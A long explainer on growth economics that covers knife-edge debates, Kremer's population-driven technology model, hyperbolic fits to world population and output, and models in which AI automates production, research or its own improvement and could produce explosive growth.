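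Philip Trammell makes a different objection to the later Schumpeterian models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products and the economy drops half the products, each remaining product has twice as many researchers and improves twice as fast. If the economy keeps dropping products, growth keeps accelerating. Most of these models also assume that enough of the remaining goods can make up for the lost variety. Taken literally, they imply that an economy could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by dropping products fast enough. Trammell finds this implausible, especially because any country or firm could have tried something like it.

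*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, a 2026 working paper published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimates that under standard assumptions, going back permanently to the range of products available in early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in consumption. It concludes that the spread of products is probably not the main reason larger populations have not grown faster.

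Young's model avoids this result because extra researchers on the same product achieve very little, so dropping products would not help much. These low returns would also limit automated research, since growth under full automation would be at most double-exponential. Trammell guesses that the rising difficulty of discovery explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity. He is reluctant to dismiss the other view because so many growth theorists favour it.

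### The knife-edge dispute

Solow criticised the AK model for relying on a knife-edge condition long before FAI made the same criticism of forecasts of explosive growth. Economists already knew that growth fades if returns to capital are slightly below constant, and Solow worked out what happens if they are slightly above.

In Solow's example, output is K^1.05, where K is capital, so 20 per cent more capital produces a bit more than 21 per cent more output. Solow thought such a small departure from constant returns might be impossible to detect. If a country invests 10 per cent of its output and its capital is initially worth one year's output, capital starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, and output becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years. If capital is initially worth three years' output, which is more realistic, it takes 600 years. With capital worth one year's output, the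 exponent would have to be about 1.00001 to delay this for a million years. Solow concluded that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect returns to be exactly constant.

The usual reply to FAI is that the charge applies more strongly to steady growth, because steady growth requires one exact value, while any higher value produces an explosion. The table shows a test of this for technology, with a constant number of researchers and growth starting at 2 per cent a year.

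| φ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | fades |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.0% | fades |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.7% | fades |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | stays at 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | infinite after 500 years |
| 1.5 | 4% | – | infinite after 100 years |

The reply is correct about Romer's model. Only one value of φ gives constant growth forever, and every higher value sends growth to infinity. But every lower value makes growth fade. Both outcomes cover a range of values, and the size of a range does not tell us whether the economy is in it. Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1, which is far into the range where growth fades.

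Trammell and Korinek show that when output pays for both machines and research and the population is fixed, growth is also exponential only when the feedback through capital and technology exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research. Based on the figures given earlier, today's returns are far below that point, so growth would not explode even if returns were slightly higher than measured.

The reply also overstates how precisely parameters must be set to produce steady growth. With φ at 0.9, growth falls only from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent in a century, and few economists could tell that apart from a constant rate. Solow's and Jones's models don't need an exact value, because growth is steady for any α below 1 in Solow's model and any φ below 1 in Jones's.

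These two models need something outside them that grows at a steady rate. In Jones's model, this is ultimately population. Steady population growth is itself a case of exactly constant returns, in which twice as many people have exactly twice as many children. This is easier to believe than exactly constant returns to capital, because children are born to existing people. But birth rates change, and the growth rate of world population has been falling since 1968, so the model gives no reason to expect a century of steady growth to continue.

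*Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) presents a model in which the growth rate is constant whether the overall returns to firms' knowledge are increasing, constant or decreasing. When returns are increasing, profits rise and new firms enter, which shrinks each firm's market share by enough to keep its own returns to innovation constant. This removes the knife-edge, but Trammell says in a comment under his post that it makes the problem of excess variety worse.

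FAI has a stronger argument than the knife-edge one: it expects the returns to research, r, to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If r were zero, the economy would not explode even with a capital exponent of 0.95. The estimate of 0.32 for r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it assumes that they will keep getting harder to find in the same way. US data show no sign yet of a collapse in returns. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, compared with almost fivefold in the previous two decades. However, the 1990s productivity boom makes the later decline look smaller, and all these data come from an economy in which people did the research.

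## Population, land and technology before 1900

Jones's model takes population growth as given, and all other growth ultimately depends on it. For most of history, though, population depended on how much food people could produce. Models that include this link produce accelerating growth, which broadly matches the historical record. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

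### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until it reaches the limit of what people can produce with the technology they have. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. In Kremer's model, output depends on technology A, land T and people L:

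Y = A T^κ L^(1−κ)

The exponent κ is land's share of output. Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate, because landlords usually took less than half the crop and some output came from outside farming even in very poor economies.

Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1, which makes output per person A/L^κ. If the population doubles and technology stays the same, output per person falls by about a fifth, because each person has half as much land to work.

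Malthus's assumption is that population rises when income per person is above some subsistence level ȳ, and falls when it is below. Kremer assumes at first that population adjusts at once, so income stays at ȳ. Then

L = (A/ȳ)^(1/κ), and so g_L = g_A/κ

where g_L and g_A are the growth rates of population and technology. With κ = 1/3, technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people, each no richer than before.

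Kuznets's idea enters as the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Everyone can use a new idea, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

g_A = bL, and so g_L = (b/κ)L

where b is a constant. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1.

The prediction applies to a population that shares ideas, and a country can use ideas from anywhere. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far better placed to use technology invented elsewhere.

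Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. With the general equation dA/dt = L^λ A^φ, the population growth rate is proportional to L^(λ−κ(1−φ)), so it rises as long as r, the returns to research, exceeds κ, land's share. If land's share were one third, the modern estimate of r by Bloom and colleagues, 0.32, would put the ancient economy almost exactly on the border between accelerating and slowing down. But one third is probably too high. Kremer also considers a version with capital in which land's share is 0.1, and an r of 0.32 is then easily enough for acceleration.

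### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the model's prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to population size, using estimates of world population that begin with 125,000 early humans in 1 million BCE. Each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher (standard error 0.026). Population size alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires.

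The table shows average growth calculated from Kremer's population figures, next to the rate the fitted line gives for the population at the start of each period.

| Period | Population at start | Actual growth a year | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 million | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 1000–200 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 200 BCE–1500 CE | 150 million | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
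| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.59% | 0.47% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.03% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.90% | 1.58% |

From 200 BCE onwards, the fitted line is within about 30 per cent of the actual growth rate. Before then it is much too low, even allowing for population growth within each period. The growth rate also more than halved after 200 BCE, although the population was three times as large as in 1000 BCE. The close overall fit therefore depends heavily on the last few centuries. When Kremer gave more weight to long periods, whose average growth rates are less erratic, the slope hardly changed but the line explained only 62 per cent of the variation.

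Population growth accelerated somewhat before modern industry. Kremer calculates that population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600.

Technology might also have accelerated by itself, with population following. To produce the same pattern without any effect from population, φ would have to be about 4, so that each doubling of technology made progress eight times as fast. Kremer rejects this because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War and growth did not speed up by nearly that much.

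### Regions cut off by the sea

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, so people on either side could no longer exchange ideas. If population drives technology, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced faster. The table compares population density in about 1500 with the density Kremer's model gives when fitted to the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa).

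| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², c. 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On the even smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

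The model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To match the Old World, Kremer had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in the regression, and even then the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The comparison also covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might be enough to explain why Australia did not develop farming.

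### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Income per person never rises in the simple model. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to respond to income. Population growth increases with income up to a certain level, then declines as income rises further, because better-off parents have fewer children. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and they may prefer to educate a few children well.

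In this version, the acceleration eventually ends itself. As population grows, technology improves faster, and population can keep up only if income rises a little. At some point technology improves too fast for population to keep up at any income. Income then rises quickly, families get smaller, and population growth falls.

Davidson dates the fall in birth rates in developed countries to about 1880. After that, only the feedback through capital and technology remained, and its combined returns of about 0.65 are too low to keep growth accelerating. Such models therefore imply that growth should stop accelerating soon after 1880, as growth in output per person did in the richest countries. World population growth kept rising until 1968 because the demographic transition reached poorer countries later.

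This success is less impressive than it looks, because the economists who built these models already knew that birth rates had fallen and added a mechanism to match. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and separate studies of income and family size support it. A reader replying to Roodman argued that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, so the failure of this one should not puzzle anyone for long.

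### Two curves that reach infinity

The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted to world population in 1960 was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Its typical error on past data was about 7 per cent. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of 1.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's simple model, although the three had no economic theory behind the curve. They reasoned that people who can communicate are able to work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

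The table compares the curve with the actual population, using Kremer's data up to 1990 and Gibbs for 2026.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | just over 8 |

For three decades the actual population was larger than the curve implied. It grew by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, compared with about 1.6 per cent on the curve. Growth began to slow in 1968, but because of this lead the curve did not overtake the actual population until the mid-1990s.

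In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, the complexity researcher Luis Rocha (2026) argues that judging the curve as a forecast misses its point. Rocha says the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population within bounds. The 1960 paper estimated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half for population to stabilize. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate has roughly halved since then, though population is still growing.

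Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models the growth rate of world output Y as sY^B, plus a constant that allows for depreciation, plus random shocks. The exponent B corresponds to ε, and Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date at which modelled output becomes infinite is 2047 in the preferred version and ranges from 2041 to 2060 with other selections of the data.

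Roodman's model closely matches the historical figures it was fitted to, most of which fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. A harder test is to fit the model only to earlier data and predict the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. The model therefore underestimated growth during industrialisation and has overestimated it recently.

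Roodman's projected date for infinite output has also moved later. With data ending in 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it 16 years later, to 2047. If world output keeps growing at about its recent rate, the projected date will keep moving later.

### Guesses, jumps and other causes

Much of the early data is guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the ancient population figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted by Roodman). Roodman uses margins of error of plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700.

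Figures for early output are weaker still. Roodman starts from a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps between the few later estimates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average world income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans became richer after the Black Death. The output series before 1500 is therefore derived largely from the population series and provides little independent evidence.

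Errors like these cannot remove the acceleration over the whole record. If there were 8 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, average growth over the next 10,000 years would fall only from 0.037 to 0.031 per cent a year. When Roodman scaled the early output figures up and down in line with their margins of error, the median date at which his model projects infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. But the data are too poor to show clearly whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps.

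In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that economic growth speeds up in jumps. In his model, world output is the sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. If farming produces 1,000 units and grows by 0.1 per cent a year, while industry produces 1 unit and grows by 3 per cent, total output grows slowly for a long time. After 238 years industry has caught up with farming, and total output is growing by about 1.6 per cent a year. A century later it is growing by nearly 2.9 per cent, and the rate then levels off just below 3 per cent. The model produces this acceleration without a feedback loop.

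Some of the evidence fits jumps better than a smooth curve. Population growth slowed after 200 BCE, and output grew unexpectedly fast in the nineteenth century. Kremer found no sign of a break in 1800 when he tested the whole period, but did find one when he used only data up to 1960. According to Davidson, most research on very long-run growth emphasises a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Ben Garfinkel suggests that this change was slow, which would explain why growth kept rising from 1500 to 1900. An earlier jump probably came with farming.

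Jumps do not rule out explosive growth, since another could follow. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps to a future economy that doubles in a matter of days. But jumps do weaken the case for fitting a hyperbola to past growth and extending it.

Garfinkel raises a more basic objection, arguing that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the Industrial Revolution. If so, Kremer's loop would explain most of history poorly. Other economists treat institutions, such as secure property rights, as more fundamental. Kremer accepts that institutions matter a lot when comparing countries or short periods, and that some populous countries have produced little research, but replies that such differences tend to average out over thousands of years. He also objects that theories with a single break treat everything before it as stagnation, even though the wheel and the plough were invented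 in that time.

### Machines in place of people

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that ended when birth rates fell. More output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and those ideas would raise output again. Growth accelerated when higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas. By default, Davidson expects it would accelerate again if machines could replace people in both production and research.

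Long-run history gives this argument some support. Growth rates did rise greatly, which shows that steady growth is not a law of economics. The evidence that population caused the rise is suggestive, but it does not rule out geography or institutions as the main cause. Davidson thinks the loop probably played an important part, but that there were also major structural changes around the Industrial Revolution. Neither fitted curve is a good guide to dates.

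In a Malthusian economy, extra food led to extra people without anyone planning it, whereas extra machines require somebody to invest. The demographic transition shows that people can respond to greater wealth in ways that end an acceleration thousands of years old. But a computer takes far less time to build than a worker takes to grow up, so a loop that ran through machines could be much faster.

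Erdil and Besiroglu think that Kremer's kind of model explains history fairly well, but they would find the argument about AI persuasive even if the model did not. They estimate the returns to research from modern US data, so their estimate does not depend on how many people were alive in 10,000 BCE.

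## Machines in place of workers in production and research

Davidson expects AI to restart the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. Whether it does depends on which work the machines take over. Aghion and colleagues consider four cases: machines that do all the production, machines that do all the research, machines that do part of both, and an AI that improves itself.

### Machines that make everything

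If machines can do every task in production, capital's exponent rises to 1:

Y = AK and dK/dt = sY − δK, so capital grows at the rate sA − δ

This is the AK model again. Solow objected that nobody had a reason to expect exactly constant returns to capital. The replication argument gives a reason here, because a second set of machines can make a second set of goods without extra workers (though land and materials could still run short). Trammell and Korinek describe A in this economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

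Suppose A is 0.3, the economy invests 30 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year. Output then grows by 4 per cent a year for ever. Output no longer depends on the workforce, but it still grows exponentially.

Now let technology improve by 2 per cent a year. Output grows at the rate

g_Y = g_A + sA − δ

which starts at 6 per cent and passes 21 per cent after 50 years.

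| Year | Growth, A fixed | Output, A fixed | Growth, A rising | Output, A rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 6% | 1 |
| 25 | 4% | 2.7 | 12% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 4% | 7.4 | 21% | 510 |
| 75 | 4% | 20 | 37% | 670,000 |

In Solow's model, the same improvement in technology produces steady growth, because diminishing returns to capital limit the growth from extra investment. An AK economy has no diminishing returns to capital, so every improvement permanently raises the growth rate of the stock of machines. Growth therefore keeps accelerating, but A, and therefore output, stays finite at every date, which makes this a Type I explosion.

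Growth takes off whenever σ between machines and workers is above 1, so the machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines build more machines without workers, but consumer goods still need workers. If capital's exponent in making consumer goods is a third and the number of machines grows by 21 per cent a year, consumption grows by 7 per cent a year. This result holds only if σ is exactly 1 in making consumer goods. If it were lower, the supply of workers would limit consumption however many machines there were.

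Full automation could arrive without a sudden breakthrough. If robots can do any job but are too expensive to use, they can still become worth buying as firms accumulate other equipment and wages rise. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a model in which, if α = 1/3, firms start using robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. A robot would then be worth building at any price below about $850,000, provided it lasted as long as other equipment and cost nothing to run. On these figures, the lack of a robot that can do every job is a bigger obstacle than price.

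### Machines that do all the research

Suppose instead that people still make all the goods, while machines do all the research:

Y = AL and dA/dt = K A^φ

The workforce L is constant. Better technology raises output, part of that output becomes new machines, and these machines improve technology further. Aghion and colleagues show that technology and output reach infinity in finite time if φ is above 0.

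They ignore depreciation and choose units so that sL = 1. Technology then grows at the rate K A^φ/A, and capital grows at the rate A/K. The product of the two rates is A^φ, because K cancels.

Technology must eventually grow faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant, and so would capital's growth rate. But technology's growth rate, (K/A) × A^φ, would keep rising, which is a contradiction. The product of the two growth rates is A^φ, so the larger one, technology's, eventually exceeds A^(φ/2). Technology therefore grows at least as fast as it would under hyperbolic growth with ε = φ/2.

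The US estimate of φ is about −2.1, far below what this requires. If machines enter research with an exponent λ instead of 1, the condition becomes r > 1, where r is again λ/(1−φ). Both the estimate of 0.32 by Bloom and colleagues and the higher figure of 0.6 are well below 1.

With r = 0.32 and a constant workforce, growth therefore fades even after machines have taken over all research, but more slowly than with a fixed number of human researchers. With those human researchers and λ = 1, each doubling of technology takes 8.6 times as long as the one before. With machines, it eventually takes 4.3 times as long, because the economy can supply twice as many research machines each time technology doubles. If the population is growing, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half.

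These long-run figures leave out a potentially very large initial burst of research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the computing power of those chips had been doubling about every ten months. The burst might also lead to machines that automate production sooner, in which case research would not remain the only automated sector for long.

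### Partial automation

The economist Joseph Zeira showed in 1998 how automation can change capital's exponent, α. In his model, production consists of many tasks, and machines can do some of them. If the tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If technology improves by 1.3 per cent a year, raising α from one third to two thirds raises annual growth in output per person from about 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent. Growth then stays at the higher rate, so output per person still grows exponentially, but faster.

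Aghion and colleagues add partly automated research:

Y = A^θ K^α L^(1−α) and dA/dt = K^β S^λ A^φ

Here θ measures how strongly ideas raise output, β is the exponent on machines in research, and S is a fixed number of human researchers. Output reaches infinity in finite time if

[θ/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)] > 1

Each bracket is one half of the feedback loop. If technology improves by 1 per cent, capital eventually rises by θ/(1−α) per cent, because higher output pays for more machines. If capital rises by 1 per cent, technology eventually improves by β/(1−φ) per cent. When the product of the two brackets is above 1, each round of feedback adds more than the last. When it is below 1, growth fades unless the population is growing.

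Aghion and colleagues give an example in which α, β and φ are all one half. The condition is then θ > 1/2, so growth could explode with people still doing half the production tasks and half the research tasks. But the US estimate of φ is far below one half.

The condition is easier to compare with data if θ is 1, as in most growth models. Let b be the share of research that machines do, measured by their weight in the research equation. The condition becomes

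α + b r > 1

The table gives the value that α must exceed. It is about one third today.

| Share of research done by machines | α needed if r = 0.32 | α needed if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The result is very sensitive to r. If r is 0.32, the economy reaches the threshold only if machines take over more than half of what people now do in production, even after they have taken over all research. If r is 0.6, automating all research would bring the economy close to the threshold with little change in production.

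Crossing the threshold would still not make growth fast immediately. Suppose r is 0.6, λ is 1, machines do all the research, and α is 0.5, well above the required 0.40. If capital initially grows by 3 per cent a year, the model reaches infinity only after about 530 years.

All of this assumes that tasks combine in Cobb–Douglas form, so that enough machines can make up for a shortage of people in the remaining tasks. Zeira's model also implies that automation raises capital's share of income, yet that share stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century while automation continued. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion seems to require machines to do every task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that in that case the remaining human tasks slow the acceleration considerably.

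### A wrong proof and two repairs

The published proof of the condition for partial automation contains an error, although the condition itself is correct. Aghion and colleagues tried to reuse their argument from the case of fully automated research, where K cancels out when the two growth rates are multiplied. With partial automation, the product usually still contains K, raised to the power α+β−1, so a proof has to establish how large K is compared with A. Philip Trammell noticed that a step in the argument did not follow, and Charles Jones has since marked that step as wrong in the margin of the online copy.

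Trammell's own proof bounds capital (K) above and below by powers of technology (A). Suppose θ = 1 and the condition holds, so that both growth rates eventually keep rising. Capital's growth rate can rise only if technology grows at more than 1−α times the rate of capital, which limits how large K can become for a given A. Technology's growth rate can rise only if capital grows at more than (1−φ)/β times the rate of technology, which limits how small K can be. Trammell replaces K with its lower limit if α+β is above 1, and with its upper limit if α+β is below 1. In both cases, technology's growth rate rises at least as fast as some positive power of A, which is enough for A to become infinite in finite time.

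Jones was glad that the proof was not trivial but suspected that a neater one existed, and came to regard the problem as an excellent test for AI models. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes the answer that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave on 13 December 2025.

It begins by replacing capital and technology with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). If depreciation is ignored and the constants are left out, the equations become

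dk/dt = a^p and da/dt = k^q, where p = θ/(1−φ) and q = β/(1−α)

Each variable now grows at a speed that depends only on the other, and p times q is the left-hand side of the condition for an explosion. ChatGPT reached the next step by differentiating da/dt, but dividing the first equation by the second gives the same result:

dk/da = a^p/k^q

Moving k to one side and adding up shows that k^(q+1) becomes proportional to a^(p+1) as both grow. Putting this back into the equation for a gives

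da/dt ∝ a^η, where η = q(p+1)/(q+1)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, so a reaches infinity in finite time if η is above 1. That requires qp + q > q + 1, which simplifies to pq > 1. Depreciation does not change the result, because it subtracts only a multiple of k, which a^p outgrows once a is large.

Jones said, "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" The mistake doesn't change the economic conclusions, since both proofs lead to the original condition.

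### An AI that improves itself

In the fourth case, an intelligence explosion comes first and economic growth follows. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and let the AI's cognitive ability C improve according to

dC/dt = C^(1+φ)

Ability reaches infinity in finite time if φ is above 0.

Aghion and colleagues use the symbol φ in two ways. In the research equation, φ is the exponent on existing technology. In the self-improvement equation, it is the exponent minus 1. The two uses agree only if research effort rises in proportion to ability, as it would for an AI working on itself with λ = 1. If a fixed team of people did the research, a φ of 0.5 in the research equation would make growth fade, because an explosion would require an exponent above 1. Aghion and colleagues use the second meaning again when they discuss limits to search, so the same value of φ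 can mean different things in different parts of their chapter.

If the AI's research effort is proportional to its ability, the condition is again r > 1, whatever the value of λ. An AI that is 1 per cent better does 1 per cent more research, and to meet the condition, that extra research must eventually improve the AI by more than 1 per cent. The estimates for the whole economy don't meet this condition, but some estimates for AI software and computer chips do.

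Even an infinitely intelligent AI might not do much for output directly. If physical tasks are essential, brilliant planning cannot replace the building work. The larger effect would come through research into physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues write P for productivity at these tasks and assume

dP/dt = C^ψ F(K, L)

where F is the contribution of capital and labour, and ψ is positive. When C goes to infinity, so does P, and output follows.

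This equation largely assumes the conclusion, because it lets intelligence speed up physical innovation without limit. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that P might have a ceiling instead. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also need information that only real economic activity generates. Engineers learn from running factories, and AI models have improved partly because the internet supplied so much text to learn from. If such information is essential, even a vast number of AI systems as capable as Einstein would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

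### Automating both at once

The strongest result comes from combining the first two cases, so that machines do all the production and all the research:

Y = AK and dA/dt = K^λ A^φ

Without depreciation, capital grows at the rate sA. To see how technology keeps up with capital, divide the equation for A by the equation for K:

dA/dK = K^(λ−1) A^(φ−1)/s

Collecting A on one side and adding up shows that A settles into proportion with K^m, where

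m = λ/(2−φ)

Capital's growth rate is proportional to A, and therefore to K^m. This is hyperbolic growth with ε = m, and m is positive for any φ below 2. Growth therefore accelerates to infinity even if ideas get much harder to find.

With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, m is about 0.24. If capital initially grows by 20 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after 1/(0.24 × 0.2), or about 20 years. The table shows this path, with technology, capital and output all starting at 1.

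| Year | Growth of capital | Technology | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 39% | 2.0 | 16 | 30 |
| 15 | 75% | 3.7 | 220 | 820 |
| 18 | 164% | 8.2 | 5,600 | 46,000 |

Output rises thirtyfold in the first ten years, while technology only doubles. Most of the growth comes from machines building more machines, which better technology speeds up. A slower start delays the explosion proportionally. With a starting rate of 4 per cent, output becomes infinite after about 100 years.

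Harder research also delays the explosion but does not prevent it. If φ were −10, each doubling of technology would take about 2,000 times as much research as the one before. With the same 20 per cent start, the model would still reach infinity after 60 years. When people made the goods, an explosion required r to exceed 1. It no longer does, because machines can multiply exponentially without new ideas, so the supply of research keeps growing however little each machine discovers.

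### Increasing returns to everything that investment can build

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a more general result that does not depend on a particular list of inputs. Suppose an economy can build all its inputs by investing output, and doubling them all multiplies output by 2^d. If d is above 1, these accumulable inputs have increasing returns.

Let the economy invest so that the inputs stay in the same proportions, and let Z be their overall scale. Output is then proportional to Z^d, and Z rises at a speed proportional to output. A small rise in Z increases output in proportion to Z^(d−1). Multiplying the two effects, and using the fact that Z is proportional to Y^(1/d), gives

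dY/dt ∝ Y^(2−1/d)

Growth is exponential if d equals 1, and hyperbolic with ε = 1 − 1/d if d is larger. If growth starts at 20 per cent a year, output reaches infinity after 55 years when d is 1.1 and after 10 years when d is 2.

Technology does not fit this scheme neatly, because ideas get harder to find, while a firm can build its thousandth machine as easily as its first. Erdil and Besiroglu first try keeping technology in a fixed proportion to the other inputs. With constant returns to those inputs, this guarantees an explosion only if r is above one half, and 0.32 is too low. If an economy needed ideas and machines in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, slow research would limit growth in the whole economy.

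In standard growth models, though, technology multiplies the output of everything else, so it can grow more slowly than the stock of machines and still add to the acceleration. With d now standing for the returns to the other inputs alone, Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition for an explosion introduced earlier:

r + d > 1

This agrees with the condition for partial automation when machines do all the research.

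In their version, research uses part of the economy's output, whereas in the previous model it used machines directly. Better technology therefore increases research effort as well as production. With d = 1, λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, and capital again growing by 20 per cent at first, the model reaches infinity after about 15 years instead of 20. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

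The proof fixes the shares of output that go to research and to each kind of machine. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that these shares may not be the best ones, but argue that, unless markets fail badly, it is enough that some feasible pattern of investment produces an explosion. The proof shows what an economy could do if all its inputs could be accumulated, but leaves open whether investors would choose to do it.

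### Limits to search

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples. One is that ideas may get harder to find, whether people or machines do the searching. They compare research to fishing, and point out that AI may improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

Research could be getting harder for two reasons, and AI would affect them differently. If people have already found the easiest ideas, machines face the same problem. But Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, has argued that part of the difficulty is a burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, and a human brain can hold only so much. An AI that can take in far more existing knowledge might escape much of this burden.

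Trammell and Korinek give further reasons why machines might get better returns from research than people do:

- Human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, while extra computing power can go into one larger, closely connected system.
- A developer can run many copies of its best model, which avoids the fall in average talent as research expands.
- Many discoveries combine existing ideas, and an AI may be able to consider larger combinations than a person can.

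Allowing for the second point gives the higher r of about 0.6. Nobody has measured the other two effects for the economy as a whole, so an r above 1 for automated research is possible but has little direct evidence.

This objection is strong against the cases that automate only research, because they produce an explosion only if r exceeds 1. It is much weaker once machines also do all the production, because any constant φ, however negative, then leads to an explosion.

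A stricter limit, such as a maximum speed of progress, would change that. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell suggests that perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Experiments take time, and some have to wait for the results of others. If technology can never improve by more than a certain percentage a year, full automation gives at most a Type I explosion. Growth can still become very fast. With the figures from the AK example, but technology improving by 10 per cent a year, output growth rises from 14 per cent to more than 70 per cent within 20 years. The speed limit might also rise as technology improves, since better equipment allows faster experiments, but Trammell and Korinek say one can only speculate about how much.

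The other possibility is that the number of useful discoveries is finite. Once the economy has made them all, A stops rising and growth settles at sA − δ. Output then never becomes infinite, but it can still grow rapidly. If technology in the AK example could improve only tenfold, output would end up growing by 85 per cent a year. Growth would stay near today's rates only if discoveries ran out very soon or if something other than ideas held back the machines.

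### When nobody profits from research

Another objection is that faster innovation reduces the reward for research by shortening each firm's monopoly. Aghion and colleagues present a model in which AI speeds up innovation so much that people stop doing research and growth ends.

Each innovation in the model has two stages. First, a new general technology appears, after T years on average. People then do research to turn it into a product. If R people do this work and each makes μ innovations a year, average growth is

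g = ln q/(T + 1/(μR))

where q is the factor by which each innovation multiplies quality. AI shortens the first stage, and in the extreme case T falls to zero. Aghion and colleagues write that human research "obviously" falls to zero as well.

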